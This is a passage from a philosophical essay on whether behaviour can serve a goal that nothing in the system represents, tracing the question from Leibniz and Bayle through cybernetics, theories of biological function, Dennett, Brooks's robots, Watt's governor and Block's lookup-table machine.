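None of this made Leibniz a materialist. He thought that Caesar had a soul full of representations, but that it never moved his body. He called the agreement between soul and body *pre-established harmony*, and explained it with a pair of clocks that always show the same time. The clocks might agree because they are connected, because a man keeps adjusting them, or because each was built so well that it keeps perfect time by itself. The man corresponds to the God of the occasionalists. Leibniz thought that soul and body agree in the third way.

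Leibniz held that a soul's states follow one another according to its perceptions and desires, and a body's according to the laws of motion. In the 1705 paper, he wrote that everything happens in souls as if there were no body, and in bodies "as if there were no souls". When Caesar decides to go to the Senate, his soul represents the Senate and wants to be there, while his legs move because nerves and muscles push them. God has arranged for the desire and the movement to occur together, but neither causes the other. Leibniz applied this even to abstract thought, because he believed people always think with the help of words or symbols, which have counterparts in the body.

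In Leibniz's account, the soul represents an end and the body moves towards it. Cudworth and Bayle had argued about whether something can bring about an end without knowing about it. Leibniz answers that every human body does so, although a soul that knows the end accompanies it throughout.

The separation is not complete, because Leibniz also said that Caesar's ambition is "represented in his body". He thought that everything else in the universe affects every particle, so a sufficiently perceptive mind could read the future in any one of them. But nothing in Caesar's legs reads this information. As with tree rings, only an outsider can read it, in this case God.

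Rutherford, in *Bayle's Dog and the Dynamics of the Soul*, argues that for Leibniz the activity of bodies ultimately derives from souls, or from things like souls. If that is right, "as if there were no souls" describes how to explain a particular movement, and does not mean that bodies could exist or act without souls. Even on this reading, no soul steers a body, and knowing what a soul wants adds nothing to the mechanical explanation of where the body goes.

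Leibniz granted the materialists that nothing a person does outwardly could refute the view that people are only machines. His own reasons for believing in souls were that each of us is aware of an "I" and that shapes and motions cannot explain perception. He attributed souls to other people because he thought it reasonable to suppose that they are like us. So if he was right about bodies, no observation of behaviour could show whether a representation of its end accompanies it.

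### Which of Bayle's objections survive

Bayle's objections about the body mostly fail if we accept Leibniz's conception of God. Bayle asked how a blind force could obey instructions it had received decades earlier and never understood. Leibniz answered that the body has no instructions to remember, because its structure determines what it does. Bayle also doubted that such a complicated machine could stay on course for a lifetime while hot, cold, wet and dry particles battered it from every side. But God took those particles into account when he planned the body, so they can disrupt the plan only if he overlooked something.

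Bayle's objections about the soul are harder to answer. Leibniz held that a soul has no parts and produces the whole series of its own states without help. Bayle compared it to an animal that God has created to sing from a particular score. God must put the score in front of the animal, store it in its memory, or arrange its muscles so that the right notes come out. A soul without parts seems to have nowhere to keep a score, and it isn't aware of its own future. Leibniz replied that the score consists of the soul's present perceptions, most of which are too faint and too numerous for it to notice. Each perception tends to produce others. The dog's soul already represented the man with the stick, though the dog was not aware of it, and this representation led to the representation of the blow. Leibniz gave music as another example, saying that we enjoy a harmony because the soul counts the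 beats of the vibrations without knowing that it does.

Rutherford thinks that Leibniz and Bayle disagree partly over the word "possible". Leibniz called something possible if it involves no contradiction. Bayle wanted to be shown how a thing without parts could do what Leibniz said it does. Rutherford finds this demand reasonable by Leibniz's own standards, since Leibniz refused to accept powers that nobody could explain. Rutherford also finds two difficulties in Leibniz's reply. First, it explains the soul's changes by the mechanical laws that govern the things the soul represents, although Leibniz had said that souls have laws of their own. Second, it risks being circular, because elsewhere Leibniz traced mechanical laws back to the activity of soul-like things.

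For the body, Leibniz could point to a machine that craftsmen knew how to make and ask Bayle to imagine a better one. He had nothing comparable for the soul, and unconscious counting shows at most that some of its operations escape our notice. Bayle praised the theory and said it would solve all the difficulties once Leibniz had fully developed it. But he never adopted it, and Roinila (2016), in *Leibniz, Bayle and the Controversy on Sudden Change*, judges that the two men left the matter unresolved. Leibniz wrote his public reply in 1702, but it did not appear until 1716, ten years after Bayle's death.

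### Where Cudworth and Leibniz put the knowledge

Cudworth and Leibniz both held that God alone fully understands why a body should have the form it has, but they disagreed about what carries out his plan. Cudworth thought a plastic nature does so by working from a model of the body. Leibniz thought the body itself does so, through organised matter that he called "material plastic natures". This matter works without a model because the arrangement of its parts serves the same purpose.

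Leibniz thus accepted that matter can produce an animal without knowing anything about it, a conclusion Cudworth's defenders had tried to avoid. He kept the argument for God by asking who arranged the matter. He also claimed to have a new proof. Innumerable souls and bodies agree perfectly without affecting one another, he said, so they must have a common cause of infinite power and wisdom. The inference is strong if this agreement exists, but an atheist who believes only in bodies that push one another has no such agreement to explain.

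The two views also differ over failures. Cudworth believed that a higher providence corrected the bungles of plastic nature, whereas Leibniz left it nothing to correct. He said it would be "the strangest of absurdities" for a machine to miss its destination if God had laid down its course. On his view, a calf born with two heads must be just what the plan provided for, as part of the world God judged best overall, so no failure can count against the theory. Someone who saw the calf without knowing the whole plan could not tell whether the machine had worked.

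## Can design or natural selection give behaviour its purpose?

Leibniz could count a two-headed calf as a success only by assuming that God had planned it. In the twentieth century, engineers, biologists and philosophers looked for a way to tell what a thing is for, and when it has failed, without appealing to God's plan. Some looked at how the thing behaves and others at how it came to be there. Many hoped to show that behaviour can serve an end that nothing in the system represents, as Cudworth had claimed for his plastic natures, but without relying on God's ideas.

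### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) started from behaviour. The paper grew out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to some final condition. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gun's is not either, since a gun can also be fired at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is "intrinsically purposeful", because signals from the target correct its course. This is *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls what the machine does next.

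Suppose a torpedo is 10 degrees off course. If it corrects half the error at each step, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If it corrects by two and a half times the error, it swings to 15 degrees off on the other side, then to 22.5 degrees off on the first side, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed similar growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water as they lift it to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

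This definition doesn't require the torpedo to represent its target, or a future event to cause a present one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who developed it further, said that a goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes (*plasticity*) and adjusts when something pushes it off course (*persistence*). His standard example was mammalian blood, which stays about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But the definition is too broad, because a marble in a bowl also meets both conditions, since it rolls back to the bottom from any side.

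Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the variables that govern a system to be independent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives a counterexample to each of several readings of this requirement. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing. If two independent forces must pull the system back, a steel bob hanging over a magnet qualifies. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the bob, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood.

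Bedau thinks the problem comes from trying to define goals without mentioning value. Mentioning value helps more with mammals than with torpedoes, since hitting a ship does a torpedo no good. One could instead accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree. This is more reasonable than it sounds, but it means that a system can be goal-directed without doing much.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

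In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a more serious problem for the feedback account. A cat may crouch for an hour in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse to supply feedback. It doesn't help to say that the cat is responding to something present, such as the hole, because a cat whose goal was to be near the hole would already have achieved it.

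A better reply is that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out. But it would probably also get up and drink if somebody put down a bowl of cream, and nobody thinks it is crouching there to get cream. The cat's actual behaviour gives it too few goals, but including what it would do in other circumstances gives it too many.

Garson reports in *Function and Teleology* that other defenders, Edward Manier and Frederick Adams, argued in the 1970s that a feedback system is goal-directed because an internal representation of the goal governs it, whether or not the system reaches that goal. This accounts for the cat, but it gives up on explaining purpose without representation. It may also be circular. The usual explanation of how a representation can be false appeals to its function. If a function is a contribution to a goal, as Nagel held, and a goal requires a representation, then that explanation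 already presupposes representation.

### Purposes from the past

Explaining purpose through history avoids the circularity. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Windscreen wipers, for example, are on the car because they clear the rain. Wright gave a similar account of behaviour, in which an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring about the goal and occurs because it tends to do so. A cat crouches at holes because crouching at holes has tended to catch mice. Since this explanation depends on past catches, the cat can be crouching for the sake of catching a mouse even if today's hole is empty and the cat has no mental picture of a mouse.

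Christopher Boorse found cases that fit Wright's definition of function but are clearly not functions. In one, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, but that is not what it is for. Such cases persuaded many philosophers that a function requires a history of natural selection. On this view, which Ruth Millikan defended most fully, a trait's function is whatever effect caused earlier examples of it to spread in place of alternatives. The leak has no function because it never competed with other leaks. The theory also allows a trait to have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan pointed out that sperm are for fertilising eggs even though hardly any of them do so.

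Selection also raises the question of how far back to look. Sight helped the ancestors of blind cave fish survive, yet biologists regard the remains of the fish's eyes as functionless rather than defective. Paul Griffiths therefore counts only selection in the recent past, the period in which the organ would probably have begun to waste away if it had not been useful.

Artefacts fit this theory less well. As Garson notes, a designer's intention is enough to give an artefact a function, so the first corkscrew had one before there were any others. Some philosophers reply that designers select too, by imagining several versions and building the best. But William Wimsatt, who was one of them, wondered about an omniscient maker, such as Leibniz's God, who might never need to compare alternatives and would still act on purpose. Design seems to give a thing its function because somebody represented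 the effect beforehand, which nobody does in natural selection. The philosopher Capraru hopes to cover both with a single definition by adding that the effect must contribute to a goal, but this requires an account of goals.

The strongest objection to grounding purpose in history is that an exact duplicate could lack that history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact copy of him. The copy's heart would pump, but the copy would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory pumping would not be the heart's function. Millikan accepted this. She was offering a theoretical definition, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O, and did not claim to capture what people ordinarily mean by "function". People can use the ordinary meaning without knowing about natural selection, as William Harvey did when he described the heart's function in 1628.

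That is a fair defence of the definition, but a purpose of this kind doesn't help us predict what a creature will do once we know how it is built. Creatures built the same way behave the same way even if their histories differ, as with the two identical plastic natures, only one of which had a maker.

### Dancing bees and wired thermostats

Quine's distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by one did not cover the pocket calculator. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had already allowed for cases like it in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). He was worried about how anyone learns a first language. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, the learner has to understand those rules, which seems to require already having a language.

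Sellars answered that behaviour can occur because of a pattern even though the creature has no idea of it. He called this *pattern-governed behaviour*. A bee returning from a field of clover turns and waggles in a way that directs other bees to the flowers. The bee does not follow instructions for the dance, but its steps don't form a dance by coincidence. Each step has an immediate cause in the bee's nerves, and bees have such nerves because the whole dance helped earlier bees to feed.

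Children learn to talk from people who already know how. Sellars later stressed that these trainers have the rules in mind, and correct the child by them, before the child can grasp any rule. So in the human case someone does represent the pattern, though not the learner. Cudworth's musician has the same limitation as an example, and the bee is a better example of a pattern that nobody ever had in mind.

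Fred Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), shows how the pattern can add something even though the nerves are enough to produce every step. When a thermostat turns on the furnace at six in the morning, the *triggering cause* is a fall in temperature, because it closes the switch at that moment. The *structuring cause* is that an electrician connected the switch to the furnace, which is why closing the switch lights the furnace and doesn't, say, open the garage door.

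Nothing in the thermostat represents the electrician's intention to heat the house, but that intention still helps to explain what the thermostat does at six o'clock, even if the electrician died years ago. Leibniz insisted that a past command can do nothing now unless it left some lasting effect in things. In this case, the lasting effect of the electrician's intention is a wire.

This is the clearest account of how a designer's intention can explain behaviour from outside the machine. But an intention can explain behaviour that doesn't fulfil it. Suppose the electrician mixes up two terminals, so that the furnace comes on when the house is already warm. His intention to keep the house comfortable still partly explains why the wires are there, but the furnace is doing the opposite of what he intended. To know whether the thermostat does what he wanted, we have to look at its behaviour as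 well as his reasons for wiring it.

Natural selection is a weaker structuring cause than design. Elliott Sober gave the example of a class that admits only children who can already read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why Sam can, since Sam learned from somebody. Similarly, selection explains why so many moths dive away when they hear a bat, but Dretske thought it did not explain why a particular moth has its wiring, which came from its genes and its growth. Design does explain why a particular thermostat has its wiring, because an electrician wired it.

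Dretske thought a creature acts for its own reasons only if an inner state controls its movements because of what that state has indicated to that creature. He found this in individual learning, as when a rat learns which sound comes before food. He did not attribute such reasons to moths or thermostats. On his view, the moth's dive has a purpose, but the moth's own grasp of what the sound means does not explain the dive.

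### The program that wanted its queen out

Daniel Dennett described a chess-program designer who criticised a rival's program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who knows about the habit can gain time by attacking the queen with less valuable pieces. But Dennett pointed out that no line of the program contains anything like "get the queen out early", and that the habit emerges from many other operations.

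Suppose a chess program scores each position partly by how many squares its pieces can move to. On an empty board, a queen near the centre can reach 27 squares, a rook 14 and a knight 8, so moves that free the queen will tend to score well. The programmer wanted the program to win, and may be dismayed when it brings its queen out early. Opponents may find it useful to treat early queen development as the program's goal, even though neither the program nor its designer represented that goal.

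Dennett called this kind of attribution the *intentional stance*. We assume that a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He contrasted this with predicting behaviour from physics or from how the designer meant the parts to work. In his view, if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour in detail, then the system really does have beliefs and desires, and we need not look for a sentence inside it that states them.

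An obvious objection is that this view attributes goals to too many things. Dennett raised it himself by imagining a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answered that describing the lectern this way tells us nothing new, since we could already predict that it would stay put without crediting it with any wishes. This answer excludes the lectern, but it makes having a goal depend partly on what other ways of predicting are available.

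Evolutionary biologists adopt something like this stance too. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) gives the example that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the young will not survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Biologists can use this explanation without believing that rats reason this way. Okasha distinguishes such talk from two other kinds of goal attribution: that a process such as an embryo's growth is goal-directed, and that an animal acts on a mental representation of what it wants. For all three, he asks whether the goals are real or whether people project them onto nature.

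Some philosophers think only goals of the last kind belong to the system. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor granted that the chess program need not contain a sentence about its queen. He thought the rules a mind works by can be built in without being written down anywhere, but that the mind must explicitly represent whatever it is thinking about. The program does represent the board and the moves it is considering. On this view, "queen out early" describes how the program proceeds, not one of its goals. That seems right as far as it goes, but the description is still just as useful to an opponent.

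Andrew Woodfield took a similar position about goals in general. He argued that the central case of having a goal is wanting something, and that we extend the idea to processes whose inner causes resemble wanting. Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole resembles a desire to be a frog. The biologist Ernst Mayr agreed that tadpoles want nothing, but thought a genetic program directs their growth. He reserved the word "purposive" for animals that represent their goals. Nagel objected that we judge a process to be goal-directed without ever seeing such a program. As Okasha says, this objection confuses how we recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it one. But Okasha also questions Mayr's reliance on a genetic program.

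The reply about ownership has some force, because a system whose goal is its own can usually do more with that goal, for instance by noticing when it has failed to achieve it. But the reply doesn't refute Wright or Dretske, who were explaining how a movement can have a purpose at all. One can accept that the moth's dive is for escaping bats while denying that the moth has escape in mind.

### What is the frog trying to catch?

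A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it, because cells in its eye respond to small, dark, moving things. The frog's strike was an awkward case for Rosenblueth and colleagues because it is too fast for any feedback once it has begun. They classed it as purposeful without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. The frog is an even harder case for anyone who wants history to determine what the snap is for.

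Suppose that almost everything small, dark and moving in the pond where frogs evolved was an edible fly. Frogs that caught flies were then also catching food and catching small, dark, moving things. When a frog meets something new, whether catching it counts as a success depends on which of these descriptions gives the purpose of the frog's behaviour.

| What the frog swallows | If the end is flies | If the end is food | If the end is small dark things |
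|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | success | success | success |
| An edible beetle | failure | success | success |
| A fly with no nourishment in it | success | failure | success |
| A lead pellet | failure | failure | success |

Sober distinguished between what is selected and what it is selected *for*. He described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through holes, so that only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their colour has no effect on whether they get through. Similarly, the nourishment in flies kept frogs alive, and the fact that it came from flies made no further difference. So "food" is a better answer than "flies" to the question of what the frog's behaviour is for.

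It isn't clear that the same test can choose between food and small dark things, because both made a difference. The frog's eye and tongue put small dark things in its mouth, and these nourished it and so let it breed. Millikan picks food, because the eye's signals were useful to the stomach only when they corresponded to food. Karen Neander picks small dark things, because detecting them is what the eye contributes. They agree about what happened, but disagree about the frog that snaps at the pellet. Millikan counts its signal as false, while Neander counts it as true and the frog as merely unlucky in its surroundings.

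Okasha points out that singling out one effect as "the" function is partly a matter of convention, because it depends on how we divide a chain of causes. His example, taken from Wright, is plankton that rise and sink during the day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they move to keep the light around them constant. But constant light helped their ancestors only by accompanying something beneficial. Wright thought this was a steady supply of oxygen, and Okasha thinks it was more likely safety from predators. If so, an experimenter and a historian would give different answers about what the plankton are doing, and both could be right.

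One could say that the frog has both purposes, since it catches small dark things in order to eat. This is sensible and usually enough, but it doesn't tell us by which standard the frog has made a mistake when it swallows the pellet. Dennett described frogs in a zoo with no flies, where keepers toss nourishing pellets past them. The frogs thrive and breed. Eventually their snapping is for catching pellets, if it is for anything so specific, but Dennett thought the purpose didn't change at any exact moment.

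Design can settle some of this because designers, unlike natural selection, can answer questions. If an engineer builds a mechanical frog to clear a kitchen of flies, we can ask her whether beetles count. She may never have thought about beetles, but she can consider why she wanted the flies gone and decide. Her answer helps to show what she intended in a case she had not listed. We could not have found that answer by examining the frog, because it was not there.

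A maker's intention may also stop being the relevant one. In Dennett's example, an American vending machine that accepts quarters is moved to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. When the machine accepts the Panamanian coin, it makes a mistake by its maker's standard but works correctly by its new owner's. Rosenblueth and Wiener had noted in 1950 that a weapon could come to pursue targets its designer never intended. They concluded that its goal is not simply whatever the designer had in mind.

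### Goals that keep the system going

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to find a standard of success in how an organism works now, without relying on its ancestors or a designer. A living body has to keep rebuilding itself, and each part depends on the others working. The heart's function is to pump at a suitable rate because the lungs, liver and veins depend on it and it depends on them. A leak in a laboratory hose can also keep itself going, but it has no function because the laboratory doesn't depend on it. On this account, the heart of Davidson's swamp copy would have a function as soon as it began beating, even though the copy has no ancestors or designer.

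Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from organs to behaviour. A habit strengthens itself each time it is performed. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a creature with goals, but a large web of habits that support one another can have conditions it needs to survive, and an action can go well or badly by helping or harming the web. In their theory, a goal is a temporary constraint that coordinates the animal's movements until the task is done, and it need not be a stored description of an outcome.

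On this account, goal-directed behaviour has three requirements. The animal must begin an action in relation to the goal, adjust or change its method when something interferes, and end appropriately, by registering success, persisting or giving up. A marble fails the first requirement because it never begins an action. The frog's case is less clear. If the frog needs nourishment to keep itself going, then swallowing a pellet is a failure, regardless of the frog's evolutionary history. But a frog that swallowed pellet after pellet and registered nothing wrong would seem not to meet the third requirement.

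Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that Jean Piaget observed in infants. An adult hides a toy several times in one place, A, and the infant finds it there. The adult then hides it in another place, B, while the infant watches, but the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between a habit of reaching and the goal the reaching was serving. The infant has made a real mistake by the standard of its own activity, so we can call it a mistake without appealing to natural selection.

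The account has trouble with behaviour that destroys the animal. Pacific salmon return to the stream where they hatched to spawn, and then die. Mayr treated reaching that stream as a clear example of a biological goal, and selection explains it easily, since the salmon that made the journey left offspring. It is much harder to see how the journey maintains the salmon. Barandiaran and Rama could say that it maintains the salmon's web of habits rather than its body, but that web also ends when the salmon dies.

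Barandiaran and Rama contrast organisms with rocks, tables and cars, which don't have to rebuild themselves to exist. A target-seeking torpedo doesn't have to either, and it destroys itself when it hits its target. By this standard, the torpedo has no goal of its own, although Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it was purposeful in itself. Any purpose it serves belongs to the people who built and fired it.

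## Which tasks can be done without representing the goal?

A torpedo can chase a ship without an inner record of the chase's purpose, but chasing is a simple task. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out how much more a machine could do without such a record. Most mobile robots of the time built a map of the room and planned a route across it before moving. Brooks thought the map caused most of their problems, because it took a long time to build and was out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. He proposed that a robot should "use the world as its own model" by looking again whenever it needed to know something.

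### Robots built in layers

Brooks's paper "Intelligence without representation" (1991) describes a wheeled robot, Allen, with a ring of sonar sensors. Brooks built its controller in layers and got each one working before he added the next. The bottom layer stops Allen from hitting things. It treats every sonar echo as a push away from the echo's source, with nearer objects pushing harder, and drives Allen in the direction of the combined push. With only this layer running, Allen stands still in an open space and retreats when somebody walks up to it. A second layer makes it wander by picking a random direction about every ten seconds and adding it to the pushes, so Allen still avoids walls. A third layer makes it explore by finding a distant open area, heading for it, and correcting its course after detours around obstacles.

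Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of it looked for shapes like tables and drove towards them. Another looked for shapes like cans and turned the robot to face them. When the wheels stopped, the arm reached out, and when something broke a light beam between the fingers, the hand closed. These parts sent each other no messages, but each left the robot in a position where the next was likely to respond. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, Herbert would carry it off as if it had found the can itself.

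Brooks rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine," but he allowed that a robot could have partial models of the world. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes this reply to critics who thought he was rejecting representation altogether.

Herbert fits that description well, since nothing in it represented an office free of cans. Allen is a less clear case. In his 1986 technical account, Brooks says that the exploring layer is given a goal as an angle to turn and a distance to travel, and keeps track of how far the robot has gone. This is very like the corridor robot that stored a cell's number and counted its way there. Brooks could fairly answer that Allen has no representation of *exploring*, which is what he wanted it to do, but the exploring layer does seem to store where the robot is going.

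The robots were also limited. Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record of it finding, collecting and delivering a can without a fault. Engineers who tried the layered design found that small changes to a low layer could force them to redesign the whole controller, because the upper layers depended on that layer's inner workings. Brooks showed that a machine can do a surprising amount without a stored goal, but it was hard to give such a machine a new job.

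### Watt's governor

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder used an eighteenth-century machine as his example in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995). James Watt needed to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the steam pressure and the load kept changing. He attached a vertical spindle to the flywheel and hung two hinged arms from it, each with a metal ball on the end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the balls swing out. The arms are connected to the steam valve, closing it as they rise and opening it as they fall.

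Van Gelder asked his readers to compare this with an imaginary governor run by a computer. It would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure it needed, work out how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Watt's device has no such steps. An equation for its arms shows what happens instead:

θ″ = (*n*ω)² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

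θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms, and *r* is the friction in the hinges. The three terms on the right describe the spin throwing the arms outwards, gravity pulling them down, and friction slowing them.

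When the arms hold a steady angle, θ′ and θ″ are both zero, and the equation reduces to cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). With arms 25 centimetres long, a spindle turning 67 times a minute holds them at about 37 degrees, and one turning 76 times a minute holds them at about 52. But the engine rarely stays at one speed. The speed moves the arms, the arms move the valve, and the valve changes the speed, all at the same time, so the process has no first step.

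Van Gelder concluded that the governor has no representations, and specifically denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Bechtel answers his arguments in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel replies that they still describe one, because we can't understand why the device works until we see that the angle registers the speed. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use. Van Gelder also objected that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation. Bechtel agrees, but says that the angle does represent the speed because the valve also uses it.

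Van Gelder then denied that there is even a proper correlation, since the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. For Bechtel, the lag just means that the angle is sometimes slightly wrong, as any representation can be. The equation partly supports him. The arms' angle, velocity and acceleration at a given moment together determine the engine's exact speed, so the moving arms do carry the full information. But the valve responds only to the angle, which is slightly wrong when the speed is changing.

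Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that representation is too simple an idea to describe two things that continuously determine each other. This seems to be the weakest of the four. A sailor's estimate of her course affects how she steers, and her steering affects the course, but she still has an estimate.

So Bechtel has the stronger argument, at least if we accept a liberal standard of representation. But he argues only that the governor represents the engine's *actual* speed. The imaginary computer also stores the *desired* speed, and no moving part of Watt's governor corresponds to it. The engine's settling speed depends on the length of the arms, the gearing and how the linkage connects to the valve. On either man's account, the governor keeps the engine near a desired speed that none of the governor's changing states represents.

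Watt wanted his governor to keep a steam engine at a constant speed, but it keeps the speed only nearly constant. If the engine has to drive an extra loom, it needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. The valve stays further open only if the governor's arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. The engine therefore settles a little below its old speed for as long as the loom is connected.

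### What a representation has to do

Bechtel's standard may be too easy to meet. In "Demands on a representational theory", the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that scientists often call a state a representation when they mean only that it is inside the system and affects what the system does. Even a purely mechanical theory of a mental ability, he argues, would include inner states that respond to particular inputs, and on the popular view those states represent those inputs. Almost no conceivable theory would then lack representations, and the claim that minds use them would be uninformative.

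Ramsey compares this to astronomy after Copernicus. Ptolemy's system needed solid spheres to keep the stars in formation as they circled the earth. Copernicus held that the earth turns and the stars stand still, so his system didn't need the spheres, but he and others still believed in them.

Ramsey therefore requires an account of how a state's content affects what the system does with the state. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that Ramsey's main targets are detectors, states that reliably respond to something in the environment. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them. By this standard, the governor's arms look like a relay between the flywheel and the valve. We can explain what they do by saying that their angle rises with the speed and closes the valve. Adding that the angle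 *stands for* the speed mainly explains why Watt put them there. Some philosophers think Ramsey dismisses detectors too quickly, especially detectors that are part of a larger cognitive system.

Ward points out that this whole debate has been about states that report how things are, and she asks when a state that *directs* behaviour counts as a representation. The heart's contractions send oxygen round the body, but it would be odd to say that the heart tells the blood to deliver oxygen. A nerve cell in the spine makes a muscle contract without representing the order "contract". Ward calls such states triggers. She proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours, as circumstances require.

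In the corridor example, machine A's setting can only drive it right, so the setting is a trigger. Machine B's stored 5 sends it right from cell 3 but would send it left from cell 7 of a longer corridor, so the 5 passes the test, as it should.

Ward expects her test to exclude many states that scientists now describe as having content, but it may not exclude enough. Many governors have a spring that the operator can tighten to make the engine run faster. The same tension can make the valve open or close, depending on the engine's speed, so it seems as good a candidate for a representation as B's stored number. We could accept that such a governor represents a desired speed, in a very modest way. Or we could require something in the machine to compare the setting with the actual speed as separate quantities. The choice affects how we classify governors with these springs, but not Watt's simplest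 design, which has no such setting.

### When the thing is not there

Allen, Herbert and the governor all respond to things that are affecting them at the time. In "Doing Without Representing?" (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that this makes them poor evidence about minds in general, and called some other problems "representation-hungry". One kind involves things that are absent, merely possible or non-existent, as when somebody plans next year's holiday or considers what would have happened if she had missed a train. The other kind depends on features with no common physical sign that a sensor could detect, as when a clerk in a lost-property office has to pick out everything that belongs to one passenger, such as an umbrella and a cello.

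A system's behaviour can't be sensitive to something that has no effect on the system unless the system contains a stand-in for it. Bechtel accepts that there may well be tasks that require such a stand-in, but he thinks dynamicists like van Gelder have done a service by making people check. Many tasks that appear to need elaborate representations may turn out not to need them.

Some tasks that seem to require a memory of something absent can be done more simply. In 1913 the American psychologist Walter Hunter lit a lamp to show an animal which of three boxes held food, then put out the lamp and made the animal wait before releasing it. Hunter's rats and dogs mostly succeeded by keeping their bodies pointed at the right box while they waited. Raccoons and young children could turn away and still choose correctly. The dog's posture takes the place of the lamp, and turning the dog around would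 send it to the wrong box. Clark and Toribio could therefore count the posture as a representation, though it is much simpler than a memory of where the food is.

A system can sometimes pursue an unachieved goal without representing it, although Clark and Toribio's reasoning implies that it always needs a representation, because the goal is an absent state of affairs. When an engine is not yet running at the desired speed, its current speed is enough to make the governor move the valve the right way. Their limit applies to goals only when nothing present can guide the system, as when a cat waits at an empty mousehole.

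### A table with every answer in it

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations of a fixed length. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. When somebody types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the one so far and types its next line. It can discuss next year's holiday or who owns a cello as well as its programmers could. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

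Such a table grows very quickly as steps are added. Suppose a machine receives one of 100 possible inputs at each of 20 steps, and its response may depend on everything it has received so far. The table needs 100 entries for the first step, 100 × 100, or 10,000, for the second, and 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, for the twentieth. If the makers could fill in a billion billion entries every second, they would need about 300 trillion years to finish, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

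Block was arguing against the view that being intelligent simply *is* being disposed to behave in certain ways. He needed only a coherent description of a counterexample, not a machine that anyone could build. The same example shows that no finite course of behaviour strictly requires a representation of the goal, however clever it looks.

Such a table would be too large to build for anything but a very small task. This doesn't mean that every real machine that does a large task must represent its goal, because a machine can be compact in other ways. Herbert and the governor, for example, are compact without being tables.

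The table can work without representing the goal only because its makers had the goal in mind when they wrote it. For each of the 10⁴⁰ entries, somebody had to consider what would count as a good answer. Unlike Leibniz's God, Block's programmers can't foresee which conversations will happen, so they have to include answers even for conversations that never take place.

Changing the goal also takes more work with a table. A robot in the five-cell corridor could reach cell 5 using a table with one entry per cell: right, right, right, right, stay. If its owner wants it to go to cell 2 instead, the entries have to be right, stay, left, left, left, so the owner must change four of the five. In machine B, which stores its goal, the owner changes one number. The two machines behave identically until someone wants a different goal, so that is when to compare them.

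### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists had made much the same comparison for animals. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had proposed early in the twentieth century that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and what the animal did in it. On this theory, a rat trained with food presses a lever because the sight of the lever has come to cause pressing. The food strengthened that connection, but the connection contains no record of the food. A rival theory holds that the rat has learned that pressing produces food, and presses because it wants food. Both theories predict that a trained rat will press the lever.

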